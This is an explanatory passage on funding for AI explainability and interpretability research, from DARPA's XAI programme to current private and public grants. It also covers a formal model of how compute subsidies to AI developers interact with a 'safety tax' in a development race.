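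The largest early research programme mostly funded work on explaining opaque models. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, ran its Explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021. DARPA wanted systems that performed well and that their users could understand, trust and manage. Eleven teams worked on helping analysts to sort through images and other data, and on explaining the decisions of autonomous systems. Another team studied the psychology of explanation.

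About 12,700 people took part in the experiments, most of them online and unsupervised. In a 2021 review, David Gunning and colleagues reported that users preferred systems that gave explanations. But explanations improved users' performance only if the task was hard enough for help to matter, and some took so much effort to understand that performance suffered. Explanations tended to be most useful when the AI was wrong. These findings are more encouraging than those of the apartment-price experiment, but the teams used many different tasks and kinds of explanation, so both results may be right.

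The programme produced software tools and much better methods for testing explanations, but it didn't measure how far it had reduced the performance gap. Rudin objected to its starting point, a chart in which accuracy fell as explainability rose, because the chart wasn't based on real data. The programme ended before chatbots became widespread.

### Who pays for interpretability now?

For language models, most of this work is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to translate a network's internal numbers into concepts people understand. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, and classified 24% as mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic produced most of those. The count leaves out unpublished work and doesn't measure spending.

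Companies have several reasons to fund research into how their models work. Understanding a model may help engineers build a better one. Impressive results also attract talented researchers, though few customers notice the results. Delaney and colleagues point out that regulation has a more mixed effect. A company that understands its models well would have an advantage if the law required explanations, but its success might also encourage governments to pass such a law.

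Private funding for interpretability has grown. Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors that included Anthropic, and another $150 million in February 2026. Also in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Public grants are smaller. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation gave $9 million to a project led by Northeastern University that lets academics study the inner workings of large models. Britain's AI Security Institute started a £15 million fund for alignment research in 2025, but interpretability is only one of the topics it covers. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for a new DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness.

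Public money probably achieves more where companies have little reason to spend their own. Delaney and colleagues found that only 3% of the papers they counted were about "safety by design", which means building systems that are safe from the start, for example with mathematical proofs of how they will behave. The researchers expect companies to keep neglecting this area. Companies would probably also neglect readable models that could compete with neural networks on images, since a company that sells opaque models gains little from making them obsolete.

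### When does a subsidy feed the race?

Governments also subsidise AI developers directly, for example with cheap computing power. Whether this makes AI safer depends on what developers do with it. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who split their computing between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning a race, while safety lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. For each developer,

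$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}$$

where $X_p$ and $X_s$ are the computing spent on performance and safety, $p$ is performance and $s$ is the odds against the developer causing a disaster. $A$ and $B$ measure how productive the spending is, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ how quickly the results grow with more computing. The "safety tax", $\theta$, measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. These results apply to transparency as far as keeping a system readable uses computing and prevents disasters.

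When the developers are identical, cheaper computing raises safety only if the safety tax, $\theta$, is below $\alpha/\beta$. Suppose spending on safety and spending on performance both have diminishing returns, with $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, and the odds against a disaster start at 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of safety. A subsidy that leads a developer to double both kinds of spending multiplies those odds by $2^{0.5-0.5\theta}$. The chance of safety rises to about 91% if $\theta$ is 0.5, but falls to about 86% if $\theta$ is 2, because the extra performance then creates more danger than the extra safety spending removes.

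An enormous subsidy for one developer can work because rivals can no longer compete, so the favoured developer can win easily and spend heavily on safety. A smaller subsidy may only intensify the race. The result assumes that developers want performance only in order to win, and it leaves out the dangers of giving one company a monopoly.

Helping the most careful developer can reduce overall safety, because its rivals may cut corners to keep up, and their cuts can outweigh whatever the careful developer adds. Jensen and colleagues find that helping it is reliably better than helping a rival only if the rival thinks safety is far easier to achieve and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the careful developer instead differs by expecting a disaster to harm it more, subsidising the less careful one is often better. These findings are patterns from many numerical simulations, mostly of two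 developers, rather than mathematical proofs.

If the model is right, governments should fund research that lowers the safety tax before they make computing cheaper for everyone. They could also subsidize computing only for developers that promise a certain level of safety, a type of contract that Jensen and colleagues propose studying. In the two-firm example, paying each firm slightly more than 6 to use a transparent system would cost the government just over 12 and save outsiders 40. If the prize were 1,000, each firm would want more than 96, so the government would spend over 192 to prevent the same harm. It would also have to check that the firms were using the transparent systems.
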